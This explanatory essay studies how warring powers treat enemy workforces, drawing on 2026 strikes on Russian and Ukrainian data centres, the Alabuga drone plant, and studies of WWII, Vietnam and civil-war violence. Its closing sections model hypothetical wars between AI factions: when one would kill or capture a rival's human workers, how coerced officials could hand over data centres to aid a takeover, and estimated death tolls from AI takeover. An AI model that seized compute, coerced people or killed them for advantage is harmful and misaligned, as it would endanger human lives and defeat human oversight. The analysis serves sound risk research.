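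The facts about each warehouse therefore matter more than the speeches. Wildberries is a marketplace where independent sellers offer drone parts and body armour to anyone. Ordinary stock does not make a warehouse a military objective. Khachatryan notes that Ukraine has never accused the Russian state of buying supplies through these sites, but also reports that Zelensky said they helped to supply the Russian military. Soldiers and volunteers buy equipment online, so some parcels probably reached the front. Nobody outside the two governments can say how many, or which warehouses they passed through.

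He allows one case in which a broader attack on such a network might be justified, where military use is so common across the warehouses that a reasonable commander could expect to find it in the next one. The evidence would have to be strong and current, and previous strikes would not count. Ukraine could not defend a strike on Yekaterinburg by pointing to the 15 or so warehouses it had already hit.

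Ukraine has not formally adopted the American "war-sustaining" theory, but Khachatryan thinks its campaign puts that theory into practice. He warns that other countries could copy the campaign, since governments publish long lists of sanctioned companies with reasons why each one helps the enemy. A packer at one of these companies could not know whether her building was on an enemy's list.

### Russia and Ukraine attack each other's data centres

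After Ukraine attacked the retailers Wildberries and Ozon, Russia struck their Ukrainian equivalents, according to Daily Sabah's *Ukraine intensifies drone strikes on data centers of Russia's Yandex*. From mid-September it also attacked Ukrainian data centres. On 23 September a strike destroyed a Kyiv data centre belonging to the web host MiroHost, whose staff were in a shelter elsewhere. Only about one customer in 20 was affected, because MiroHost had reserved spare computers in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to Chris Stokel-Walker's Scientific American article, translated by Interfax-Ukraine.

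Other sites were inside ordinary office buildings. On 25 September Russia hit one that housed a data centre of the telecoms company Datagroup, which kept its services running from backups. The next day a strike shut down a Cosmonova data centre and interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). The 25 September attack on Kyiv's Solomianskyi district killed at least three people and injured seven, including a child, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). Morales's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (2026) reports that about 100,000 households lost internet access and some companies moved their data abroad.

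Russia's defence ministry gave a military reason for almost every strike, according to a summary of its statements by CNews, a Russian technology news site. The ministry said that the De Novo data centre in Kyiv processed intelligence for the Ukrainian army, that New-Telco exchanged internet traffic for Ukraine's defence ministry, and that United DC handled foreign communications for Ukraine's secret services. In early October it made a similar claim about a bank's data centre. On the night of 2 December drones hit a data centre in Dnipro that the ministry said supplied the Ukrainian army with fast internet for handling satellite images. By early December the ministry had also claimed strikes on MKM Telecom's server rooms, as Kommersant reported, and on a data centre in Vyshhorod, north of Kyiv, as the regional news site v102.ru reported.

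These statements and the Ukrainian companies' accounts name about a dozen sites, though some of the names may refer to the same building. Any of the ministry's reasons, if true, would make a data centre a military objective, because armies need to process intelligence and send it to their troops. But the ministry published no evidence that outsiders could check. The phrase "mandatory digital detox", which Meduza attributes to Russia, also suggests that the attacks were partly meant to inconvenience civilians.

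Ukraine struck Russian data centres in October. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists the first five strikes. Drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in Sasovo on 8 October, the Kaluga region on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. They hit one belonging to Sberbank, the country's biggest bank, on 14 October, and one that served the social network VKontakte on 18 October.

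Yandex had rehearsed losing one data centre, but not three in four days. Customers across Russia had trouble with banking, online shopping, maps and taxis, and some commercial courts postponed hearings because they could not reach their databases. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) reports that Fire Point, which made the drones that hit the Kaluga centre, described it as Yandex's largest, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts. Fire Point said it had disabled several sections, and Yandex confirmed that part of the centre was out of action.

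The Sasovo site housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex used to train its AI models. The company would not say whether they had survived. If they were destroyed, Yandex would struggle to replace their Nvidia A100 chips because of Western export controls on Russia. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet activist, said the attacks had put Russia far behind in AI. That may be too strong, since the A100 dates from 2020 and Russia was already well behind the United States and China.

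Russia was also more vulnerable because its law requires companies to store data inside the country, within range of Ukrainian drones. The law was meant to give the state control over information. Ukrainian companies could send their data to the European Union, where Russia would have to attack a NATO member to destroy most of it.

Zelensky explained the strikes by saying that Ukraine always responds "in mirror-like fashion". Connor Martin also describes them as retaliation in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Retaliation alone does not make the strikes lawful, because Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would have to show that each data centre was helping the Russian armed forces. That may be possible for a company that provides cloud services to hundreds of thousands of businesses,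 some of which probably make weapons.

### The drone workers at Alabuga

Data centres need few people on site, which may be why accounts of these strikes are mostly about lost services. Drone factories need many more workers, some of whom live next to the plant. Russia makes its version of the Shahed drone at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan about 1,200 kilometres from Ukraine. On 2 April 2024 Ukraine attacked the zone with a light aircraft converted into a flying bomb. Video showed it diving into a hostel. Russian officials reported at least a dozen injured and said production had not stopped.

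Ukrainian intelligence sources said the target was drone production. If the aircraft was aimed at the factory and missed, the main legal question would be whether Ukraine had taken enough care to avoid the hostel. If Ukraine aimed at the people who lived there, the attack was unlawful, because arms workers are still civilians. The public evidence does not show which was the target. Russia also had a duty to keep civilians away from its military objectives as far as feasible, and Alabuga housed its workers beside one.

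Many of these workers had not planned to make weapons. In October 2024 the Associated Press interviewed African women who had answered social media advertisements for a programme called Alabuga Start. The advertisements offered women aged 18 to 22 a free flight to Russia, a wage and training in fields such as hospitality and catering. Applicants had to play a computer game and learn about a hundred Russian words. Some of the women found out only after arriving that they would be building attack drones.

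About 200 African women were working there at the time, alongside Russian students as young as 16 from a technical college in the zone. The women came from countries including Uganda, Rwanda, Kenya, Sierra Leone and Nigeria. They described long shifts, constant surveillance, pay that shrank after deductions and chemicals that burned their skin. The Institute for Science and International Security, which has studied leaked documents from the plant, concluded that most of the programme's recruits made drones. After the strike on the hostel, Alabuga published a video in which a Kenyan woman called the attackers barbarians who had failed to frighten the workers. The video is poor evidence of what the others felt because she was speaking for her employer.

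The attacks on drone and weapons plants continued. In June 2025 debris from a drone killed one person and injured 13 at the entrance to a car factory near Alabuga. On 1 July drones hit the Kupol works in Izhevsk, killing three people and injuring 45, according to the regional governor. Kupol makes air defence systems and drones, so unlike the hostel at Alabuga, it was plainly a military objective.

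Alabuga Start continued to recruit abroad, and in August 2025 the South African government warned young women about such offers after local influencers had promoted the programme. That November, Ukrainian military intelligence claimed that Russia planned to bring in about 12,000 North Koreans to build drones at Alabuga. Further attacks may persuade Russian employees to find other jobs, but they would be much less likely to drive away North Koreans, who usually live under their own government's supervision when working abroad and cannot leave when they choose.

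## When usefulness protected a workforce and when it exposed one

A worker's usefulness can both protect her and endanger her. The power she works for has more reason to feed her, shelter her and treat her well, and its enemy has more to gain by killing, starving or capturing her. Russia could replace a frightened drone assembler at Alabuga with another recruit, but Iran had nobody with the experience of its dead bomb designers. The value of the surviving scientists gave Iran a reason to hide them and Israel a reason to look for them.

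In the table below, "the enemy" means whoever was fighting the workers' patron. For Soviet civilians that was Germany, and for forced labourers inside Germany it was the Allies.

| Workers | How easily could their side replace them? | Could the enemy hit them without hitting machines? | Could the enemy capture them? | Could their own side shield them? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germans under the blockade, 1914–1919 | Fairly easily | Yes, by cutting off food | No | Partly, with larger rations for arms workers | Soldiers ate first, and hunger spread through the cities |
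| Factory workers in besieged Leningrad | Easily | Yes, by cutting off food | Perhaps, but Hitler chose a siege | Barely | They got more bread than pensioners, and many still starved |
| Workers in German cities, 1942–1945 | Easily, until late in the war | Yes, by burning their homes | Not until 1945 | Partly, with shelters and relief | Many civilians died, and most surviving workers went back to work |
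| Workers in Japanese cities, 1945 | Easily, as many plants lacked materials | Yes, by burning their homes | Not before the surrender | Hardly, except by sending people away | Fires killed huge numbers, and millions fled |
| Soviet civilians under German occupation | Easily | Yes | Yes | No | Germany deported many of them to work |
| Foreign forced labourers in Germany | Easily, in most jobs | Rarely, as camps often stood beside factories | Yes, but only in the last months | Yes, but officials often refused | Hunger, abuse and air raids killed many |
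| Soviet arms workers sent east, 1941 | With difficulty | Yes | Yes, if they stayed | Yes, by train | They escaped capture and built tanks in miserable conditions |
| German rocket engineers | With difficulty | Yes, by bombing their housing | Not until 1945 | Partly | Most survived the raid, and the victors later recruited many |
| Iranian nuclear scientists | With difficulty | Yes, at home | No | Badly, until they went into hiding | Israel killed the most senior, then people lower down |
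| Drone workers at Alabuga | Easily | Yes, in their hostel | No | Partly, but they lived beside the plant | An aircraft hit the hostel, and recruitment went on |
| Ukrainian drone makers | Fairly easily | Hardly, as they worked in many small sites | Only by occupying the area | Yes, by scattering the workshops | Production grew |

Two of the earlier cases do not fit the table. Israel's Lavender system marked people as suspected militants, so they were not a workforce in the same sense. The strikes on data centres mainly targeted buildings and equipment, which needed few people on site.

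### Replacement, capture and shelter

Workers who were hard to replace were the best protected and also the most personally targeted. The Soviet government flew tank builders out of Leningrad, and Iran moved its scientists into guarded villas. The RAF aimed at the estate where German rocket engineers lived, and Israel drew up a list of Iranian scientists' names. The outcome depended on whether the patron could move its specialists before the enemy could reach them. The Soviet Union often managed this by train in 1941, but Iran's scientists were still sleeping at their known addresses when the missiles arrived.

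Ordinary workers were not safe either, because an attacker could target a whole district without singling out anyone in it. When the RAF bombed a street of workers' houses, a pensioner was in as much danger as the fitter next door, though the fitter at least had a factory job and the rations that came with it. Workers' usefulness endangered their neighbours and children much more readily than it protected them.

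More accurate weapons and better information reduce the danger to neighbours only if the attacker uses them for that purpose. They also make it practical to attack people of little importance. The junior militants on Lavender's list were easy to replace, but according to the officers, the army bombed them at home because finding them now took little effort.

Capture could turn workers from targets into assets, but only if the captor wanted their labour. British bombers tried to kill Wernher von Braun's colleagues in 1943, and two years later the United States was employing them. Germany, however, let Soviet prisoners starve in 1941 even though its mines were short of men, and the SS shot Jewish arms workers in Poland even though their output was rising.

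A patron's need for workers as a group did not always protect them as individuals. A German firm that could exchange sick prisoners for healthier ones had little reason to keep any particular prisoner alive.

### How governments and rebels treat the same civilians

The eleven cases differ in too many ways to show how much dependence matters. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in civil wars, where there are enough cases for statistics. Guerrillas avoid open battle and live among civilians, relying on them for food, information and recruits. A village can therefore support a guerrilla force in some of the ways a factory town supports an industrial state.

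*Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) compares 147 wars from 1945 to 2000 to find out why some included the intentional killing of large numbers of civilians. Such mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely when the guerrillas had a high level of active support from local people or were a major military threat to the government. The study concludes that mass killing is often a calculated strategy, in which a government that cannot find the fighters attacks the people who sustain them.

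The comparison cannot fully separate cause from effect, because massacres may also drive survivors to support the guerrillas. A government close to losing may kill out of panic or revenge as well as from calculation. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if governments attacked civilians because guerrillas depended on them.

Salehyan, Siroky and Wood (2014) argue in *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse* that money from a foreign state greatly reduces a rebel group's reason to win over civilians, since the group no longer has to collect what it needs from them. They tested this by combining data on foreign support for rebel groups with data on deliberate violence against civilians.

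They also found that the type of sponsor mattered. They treat the sponsor as a principal, who pays an agent to act for him but cannot watch everything the agent does. Democracies and states with strong human rights lobbies care more about atrocities, so they have more reason to restrain the rebels they pay. Rebels with several state sponsors are harder to restrain, because no single sponsor controls them. However, foreign states may choose to fund groups that already have weak ties to local people, in which case those weak ties, not the money, would explain some of the atrocities.

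The two studies are compatible because they examine violence by different sides. One links an armed group's dependence on civilians to mass killing by its enemy, and the other links it to better treatment by the group itself. If a village grows rice for 200 guerrillas, the guerrillas have a reason not to rob or kill the farmers, because they will need rice again next month. The army hunting the guerrillas has a reason to attack the village, because it can do more damage by burning the rice stores than by searching the forest for weeks.

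If a neighbouring state then starts sending the guerrillas food and money, the guerrillas need the farmers less. Salehyan and colleagues argue that this gives the farmers more to fear from the guerrillas. The farmers should have less to fear from the army, because burning the rice would now starve hardly anyone but them. This last point is an inference from the two studies combined, and it may not hold if villagers also supply information or if soldiers want revenge.

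A patron that depends on people may still treat some of them harshly. Guerrillas who rely on a village may kill a suspected informer because losing the village would hurt them so badly. Similarly, the German state needed its workers and punished those who stayed away from work.

### Whether attacking supporters weakened the guerrillas

A government may have a reason to attack guerrillas' supporters and still lose by doing it. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, studied more than 10,000 hamlets in South Vietnam from July to December 1969. They quote an American general who called the peasants the sea the guerrillas swam in and said the best way to dry it up was to bomb villages until the peasants moved into refugee camps.

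American officers in each district regularly answered long questionnaires about every hamlet. Their answers determined its rating on a five-step scale, from full control by the South Vietnamese government to full control by the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas. The researchers took the locations of air strikes from pilots' reports and counted a hamlet as bombed if at least one strike fell within two kilometres of its centre. They then looked at what had happened by December to hamlets bombed in September.

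Of the hamlets under full Viet Cong control in July, 74% of the bombed ones were still under full control in December, compared with 51% of the unbombed ones. Of the hamlets under moderate Viet Cong control, only 39% of the bombed ones had become contested or come under government control by December, compared with about half of the unbombed ones.

These gaps could be misleading, because aircraft bombed hamlets fully held by the Viet Cong about ten times as often as those fully held by the government, so bombing might simply have marked the places where the Viet Cong was strongest. Kocher and colleagues therefore compared bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that had similar population, wealth, terrain, distance from the border, and earlier control of both the hamlet and its district. In this comparison, bombing made a hamlet under full Viet Cong control about 13 percentage points more likely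 to stay that way, and a hamlet contested in July about 9 points more likely to be under Viet Cong control in December.

They also used each hamlet's July and August control ratings to predict how much it would be bombed in September, then estimated the effect of that predicted bombing on control in December, holding the September rating constant. This method requires that the earlier ratings be related to December's control only through the bombing and the September rating, which is a strong assumption. The ratings were officers' wartime estimates, so those from July and August may contain information about Viet Cong strength that the September rating missed.

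The size of the result is also hard to believe, since it implies that one extra air strike moved a hamlet well over one step on the five-step scale. In a simpler model, ten strikes made a contested hamlet only about 9 percentage points more likely to fall under Viet Cong control. The matched comparison is more plausible, although it cannot account for factors missing from the data, such as ground troop movements. Kocher and colleagues doubt that ground fighting explains the pattern, because American rules tied most bombing near hamlets to ground forces or observers. Critics have said the hamlet ratings made the war look better for the United States than it was, but general optimism would not explain why bombed hamlets did worse than similar unbombed ones.

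Dell and Querubin reached the same conclusion by a method that depends less on such assumptions, comparing hamlets that narrowly qualified for bombing with hamlets that narrowly did not. They also compared neighbouring military regions where American forces used different strategies. The strategy that relied on overwhelming firepower plausibly led to more insurgent attacks and worse attitudes towards the United States than the one that tried harder to win people over.

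Kocher and colleagues explain the failure by distinguishing selective violence, which targets individuals for what they have supposedly done, from indiscriminate violence, which targets everyone in a group or place. A farmer can avoid selective violence by refusing to help the guerrillas. If bombs fall on the whole hamlet, refusing does not protect him, and joining the guerrillas may even improve his chance of surviving.

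But indiscriminate violence has sometimes worked. The political scientist Jason Lyall found that Russian shelling in Chechnya reduced later rebel attacks. Kocher and colleagues suggest that Chechen rebels were more local, so villagers may have been able to put pressure on them, whereas the Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and outside supplies. They also note that attacks can fall without the rebels getting weaker, since rebels who fully control a village have no need to fight there.

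Downes's *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* examines Britain's war against the Boers in South Africa from 1899 to 1902. British troops burned farms and put Boer women and children, along with many black Africans, into camps where tens of thousands died. The Boer fighters lost the people and farms that had fed them, and surrendered. Britain could do this because its soldiers were on the ground and the Boer population was small. Bombers over Vietnam could destroy a hamlet, but they could not stop its people from helping the guerrillas somewhere else.

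### Limits of the comparison

The table includes only cases in which somebody attacked, captured or moved a workforce. It leaves out wars in which both sides left each other's workers alone, perhaps for fear of reprisals, so it cannot show how often usefulness leads to an attack. Valentino and colleagues avoid much of this problem by including wars without mass killing. But the civilians they studied were mostly supporting guerrillas, who can often move to another village when they lose one, while a state that loses its only tank factory has fewer choices.

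People gave the orders in all these cases, and they wanted more than military advantage. Racial ideology led Germany to murder workers it could have used. In other wars, scruples or orders held soldiers back, although commanders in Vietnam usually had little trouble getting approval for a strike near a hamlet. Leaders also expected to deal with the survivors after the war. Britain and the United States bombed German cities and then had to feed people in the parts of Germany they occupied.

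Most of the attackers also had some legitimacy to lose. In 1915 Britain tried to justify its blockade to the United States, and sponsors with human rights lobbies have reason to restrain the rebels they support. The loss was more direct in Vietnam, where the United States was bombing villages it wanted the South Vietnamese government to rule, so each family that turned to the Viet Cong counted as a failure. An attacker that only wanted to stop the villages from feeding its enemy, and had no plans to govern them, could have considered the same raids a success if they cut off the rice.

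## Whether the pattern would hold between AI factions

An AI faction that attacked its rival's workers might not plan to govern the survivors, so it might lose little by turning them against it. Whether it would gain anything depends on how much the rival still needs people and what other targets there are.

### What AI systems need from people in 2026

Cotra and Lee agree that today's AI systems probably depend on tens of millions of people. The figure is Cotra's guess, and she would like someone to map every step of production to find out how many people could die without affecting the AI systems.

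Cotra wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that if everyone died, AI systems would themselves have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, construct data centres, and build and maintain power stations. People still take part in all of these jobs. Lee thinks that machines already do most of the routine work in chip plants, and that the plants need staff partly to fix whatever breaks, including at night.

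AI systems also depend on people as owners. The law generally does not let an AI system own property or sign contracts, so a person, company or government owns every chip and power station it uses.

Intellectual work is changing faster than physical work. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. A faction might stop needing human programmers years before it stopped needing miners and electricians.

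### How long robots would take to replace them

Cotra thinks AI systems might be able to do without people within five years, and more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots do little useful work. Cotra suspects the main obstacle is the software controlling them, so better AI could put existing bodies to work. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, because they handle objects clumsily, use too much energy and break down too often. Even after a robot matches all the abilities of a human body, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair.

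*The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) starts its timeline when AI can do all the thinking that people do at work. In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then take over the physical work, and robot factories copy themselves about once a year.

Binder reaches a similar rate using US government tables that record what 402 industries bought from each other in 2017. He calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in under two years allowing for construction time. Growth would be slower at first, because the economy would start with few robots and too few machines for making them. Total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation about four.

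These estimates assume peace. Bombing would slow robot production, but a faction at war could also build more robots by cutting consumption, which now takes up about four-fifths of what Americans produce.

For some years, workers might become more valuable. If AI direction lets a worker produce ten times as much, a faction that loses her loses ten times as much output. Binder thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. He also considers an economy in which people still have to do one task in twenty. Production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other nineteen tasks could all do the remaining one. But if an enemy killed those people, the machines doing the other nineteen tasks would sit idle.

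### A rival's choice

Suppose two factions with economies of equal size are at war. One can kill or drive away the other's workers, capture them, or leave them alone and attack chips and power stations. A simple calculation can compare these choices by measuring everything in months of one faction's total output.

- *s* is the share of the rival's output that stops without the workers.
- *R* is the number of months the rival needs to replace them.
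- *T* is the number of months the war will last.
- *A* is the cost of killing the workers or driving them away, and *C* is the cost of capturing them.
- *g* is what captured workers produce for their captor, as a fraction of what they produced before.

Killing the workers is worth *s* × min(*R*, *T*) − *A*. The formula uses the smaller of *R* and *T* because the rival's loss ends when it replaces the workers or the war ends, whichever comes first. Capturing them is worth *s* × min(*R*, *T*) + *g* × *s* × *T* − *C*, since the captor also gets their labour until the war ends. The formula for killing workers also applies to attacks on chips and power stations, with *R* as the time needed to rebuild them.

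All the numbers below are illustrative. The war lasts 24 months. Captured workers produce 30% as much as they did before, roughly what German mines got from Soviet miners in 1942. Chips and power stations take 10 months to rebuild, and attacking them uses up 3 months of output.

| | Low automation | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that stops without the workers | 90% | 60% | 2% |
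| Months to replace them | 60 | 12 | 3 |
| Cost of killing them | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Cost of capturing them | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| Output that stops without chips and power | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| **Value of killing the workers** | 9.6 | 5.2 | −0.9 |
| **Value of capturing the workers** | 13.1 | 3.5 | −1.8 |
| **Value of striking chips and power** | 2.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

When automation is low, the rival needs tens of millions of people in thousands of places. Attacking them takes a lot of resources, but the rival can barely function without them. This is also when capturing them is worth the most, provided the attacker can occupy the places where they live. *AGI and War*, a LessWrong post, points out that most of the value of production now goes to people, with smaller shares going to natural resources and machines. Killing the people would therefore destroy most of what the attacker could have won.

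With partial automation, robots do nearly everything, and the rival relies on a few thousand specialists for the rest. The robots cannot finish without them, so their work matters out of proportion to their number. Like Iran's nuclear scientists, they are easy to kill if the attacker knows where they live, but they are hard to capture if the rival keeps them far from the front. Killing them is then worth about as much as striking chips and power. This result depends heavily on the inputs. If the rival could replace the specialists in 6 months instead of 12, the value of killing them would fall from 5.2 to 1.6.

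With full automation, the enemy would waste resources by attacking the workers, but their patron would also have no military reason to protect them.

#### If the war is short

In a six-month war under low automation, the value of killing a workforce of tens of millions falls to −6.6, meaning the attacker would lose more than it gained. The value stays negative unless the war lasts more than about 13 months. Attacking the specialists still has a value of 1.6, slightly below the 1.8 for striking chips and power. Ordinary workers would therefore be safer than specialists in a short war.

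AI systems that plan and fight quickly might finish a war in days, before a labour shortage mattered. But Germany also expected a short war in 1941, and when it failed to win quickly, it had to look for millions of foreign workers.

#### If chips and power are better targets

An attacker can strike both people and machines. With partial automation, the specialists it would target may also be the ones who rebuild a power station after a strike. Suppose the rival needs 12 months to replace them and can start the 10 months of rebuilding only after that. A strike on both would then stop 80% of its output for 22 months, a loss of 17.6 months of output. Subtracting the cost of 5 leaves a value of 12.6, more than the combined value of 10.2 from two separate strikes. So even if compute is the better target, the people who repair it are not safe. They may even be in more danger as a result, at least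 in a war long enough for repairs to matter.

### Labour, maintenance, legitimacy and access to compute

The calculation treats all workers alike, but a faction would need different people for different reasons, and some losses would take much longer than others to affect it. One can allow for this by subtracting the delay for each kind of loss from the length of the war.

#### Labour

A faction that lost its miners could keep going until its stock of ore ran out. An attacker that occupied the mines could put the miners to work for itself. This would be easier than in past wars if an AI system could tell each worker what to do through an earpiece, because the workers would not need to know the job. The same technology would make every worker easier to replace, so a faction would have less reason to protect any one of them.

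Competition for workers might improve how factions treated them. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI system that cares nothing for people and decides how much of their output to take. If people can move to a rival system, it takes less, because taking everything would drive them away and leave it nothing to take later. Even without rivals, a patient system would let people keep enough to go on producing. In Thompson's analysis, the worst outcome occurs only when people can neither punish the system nor leave it, and the system cares only about the short term.

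A war could bring about two of those conditions. A faction would probably close its borders to stop its workers from defecting, and a faction that might lose next month has little reason to protect next year's output. Thompson's argument also covers only the people a system controls. An enemy that could not capture them would gain nothing from their future output, so on that argument even a patient enemy would have no reason to spare them.

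#### Maintenance

A faction that lost its chip engineers could fight on with its existing chips, but only if it already had enough. Binder's growth rate for an automated economy would allow a faction's chip stock to double every year. At that rate, a faction that could make no more chips would have half as many as it otherwise would after one year and a quarter as many after two, even if none of its old chips failed. An enemy could also destroy the chips and then attack the engineers, as in the calculation above.

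*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how AI systems' need for repairs might affect their treatment of people. In the model, systems that share the same software and hardware can fail together, and people help to restore them. If people first restore the systems that have helped them, helping people becomes a kind of insurance. This insurance loses its value as AI systems learn to restore themselves, or as they become so numerous that people can help only a few of them. Systems that cannot restore themselves at all cannot drive the human population to zero in the model, because they weaken as it shrinks.

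Lo and Zhao discuss accidents and other shocks, and an enemy strike is also a shock. A faction would have good reason to treat its repair crews well, and an enemy would have good reason to attack them, because their repairs would make the enemy's strikes less effective.

#### Legitimacy

The formula does not fit legitimacy well, because people an AI system needs only for their consent are often easy to replace. If an enemy kills a company director, the company can appoint another within days. Killing such people would weaken the rival only if it frightened many others into refusing the job.

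Persuasion would usually work better than killing. A rival could do more damage by convincing a court or a parliament to withdraw recognition from its opponent than by killing a hundred officials. Killings might also turn the attacker's own human supporters against it, but that risk would stop restraining the attacker once it no longer needed anyone's consent.

#### Access to compute

Only a few people decide which AI system may use a data centre. Cotra expects that when AI systems need only thousands or hundreds of people, a few defectors, whether willing or threatened, could be enough to help a takeover succeed. Such people could also help one AI faction against another. An attacking faction would therefore gain more from winning over or threatening an official who controls access to a large data centre than from killing them.

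If the official refuses, the attacker can hit the data centre. Iran shut down Amazon's data centres in the Gulf without needing to find the company's technicians. But backups in other countries limited the damage from several of the 2026 strikes, so attackers might also threaten the officials who could offer a rival new computers.

### Whether the factions would bargain instead

Matthew Barnett, of the AI company Mechanize, thinks powerful AI systems would probably prefer to negotiate. He argues that war usually consumes and wastes more resources than trade, at least between rational, well-informed parties that can communicate, even if they share no values. Economists often model firms or countries as caring nothing for one another, yet these models do not predict constant war. Barnett also expects any future war to have people and AI systems on both sides, instead of all AI systems fighting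 all people.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein starts from the same theory in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* but is less hopeful. Suppose two sides are fighting over a pot of resources, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the war would destroy 20% of the pot. War is then worth 40% of the pot to each side (0.5 × 0.8), so any division that gives each side more than 40% is better for both than fighting.

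The deal becomes impossible if the two sides disagree enough about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects 0.56 of the pot from a war. No division can give both sides that much, since the total would be 1.12. Goldstein expects AI systems and people to disagree in this way, because AI abilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and the two sides might analyse evidence very differently. Two AI systems that had learned from similar data might differ less in how they analyse it.

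Changes in power would be harder to deal with. A faction that is growing quickly can promise to respect a deal, but it will soon be strong enough to demand a better one. Binder calculates that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A faction falling behind might therefore attack early. It would have a particular reason to target the people building its rival's robots, because killing them would delay the shift in power only if it happened before the robots were running.

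*Freeing Thucydides*, another LessWrong post, suggests that AI systems might find deals that human leaders cannot. Two rational rivals with completely opposed goals could avoid the destruction of a war by holding a lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning that war. This would fail if leaders had prevented their AI systems from bargaining, or if each side valued the other's losses for their own sake. The loser must also accept the result, which is difficult to ensure if it still has an army.

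### Whether they would agree to spare workers

Factions that went to war could still agree on limits. Goldstein treats this as a coordination problem and gives illustrative values to the outcomes. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3.

Each side does best by matching the other. If *q* is the probability that the enemy will hold back, then holding back is worth 0.4*q* and total war is worth 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), so holding back is better only when *q* is above one half. With these numbers, a faction that thought its enemy was even slightly more likely than not to bomb workers would bomb workers too.

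People have often solved this problem with focal points, obvious limits that each side expects the other to recognise, such as a river or a ban on gas. Goldstein argues that a focal point usually has to apply to both sides. An army may spare enemy civilians partly to protect its own, but AI systems might have no civilians or cities for people to spare in return. He therefore fears that a war between AI systems and people would be hard to limit.

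A reader of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected online that it imagines one united AI side and one united human side. Goldstein replied that his argument requires only one AI system, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with states. His argument about focal points changes when two AI factions both depend on people, because each can then lose workers it needs. If both are partly automated and each is certain to answer an attack in kind, an attacker that kills its rival's specialists deprives the rival of 7.2 months of output and loses the same amount in the reprisal. The attacker gains no relative advantage and has used up resources on the raid.

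The protection would fail if one faction automated first. With the same illustrative numbers, a fully automated faction would lose 0.06 months of output to a reprisal against its own workers, so it could attack the other side's specialists almost freely. People working for the less automated faction would be in the greatest danger when the gap in automation was widest.

A limit also needs a clear boundary. "Do not attack people" is simple, and AI systems that had learned from human writing would know the laws of war. But a faction could place human technicians beside its weapons to protect them, and its enemy might then stop respecting the limit. Goldstein discusses the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing price lists for attacks, under which an attacker that destroyed a city might lose a particular group of data centres. Rival factions could publish similar lists for attacks on workforces,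 but the threat would work only if each side had something the other could destroy.

### How many people might die

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research estimate deaths from an AI takeover, not from a war between AI systems, but the reasons he gives apply to both. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so his overall expected death toll is about half of everyone alive.

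Most of these deaths would come from AI systems expanding industry until people could no longer live on the planet, or killing people to take and keep power. Greenblatt thinks weaker systems would probably kill more people while taking over, because they would be less sure of winning. Having more hostile AI systems would also make it more likely that at least one would gain from causing mass death, for example by starting a pandemic.

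He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the systems would care at least slightly about keeping people alive, and about a 20% chance that slight care would not be enough, for example in the kind of industrial race that Christiano also fears. He also remarks that an AI system might spare people to keep human allies. A faction that needed workers would have a strong reason to do this, but only for its own people and those it hoped to recruit.

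The researcher John Clark Levin thinks the middle of this range is unlikely. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligent AI kills less than 1% of humanity, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or all but a tiny remnant, and an 8% chance of anything in between. If a takeover happens, his numbers imply that about 89% of people would die.

Levin argues that people would fight an AI system that was making the planet uninhabitable, and that the system would either lose or decide to exterminate them. He adds that armies, hospitals and power grids can hold deaths down for a long time, but that deaths rise very quickly once these defences fail. He compares the outcomes to those of airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

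Levin describes one superintelligent AI facing humanity. Two factions of similar strength might produce the middling outcomes he considers unlikely, because each would protect its own people and neither could reach all of the other's people. His point about failing defences still applies to the losing side. When a faction collapses, its workers lose their air defences, food supply and hospitals at about the same time, and their fate then depends on whether the winner wants them.

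He also doubts that dangerous AI systems would calculate as carefully as these arguments assume. When current systems defy people, he says, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or malicious persona. A faction in that state might kill workers it could have captured, or even workers it needed, as the SS did when it shot the arms workers near Lublin.
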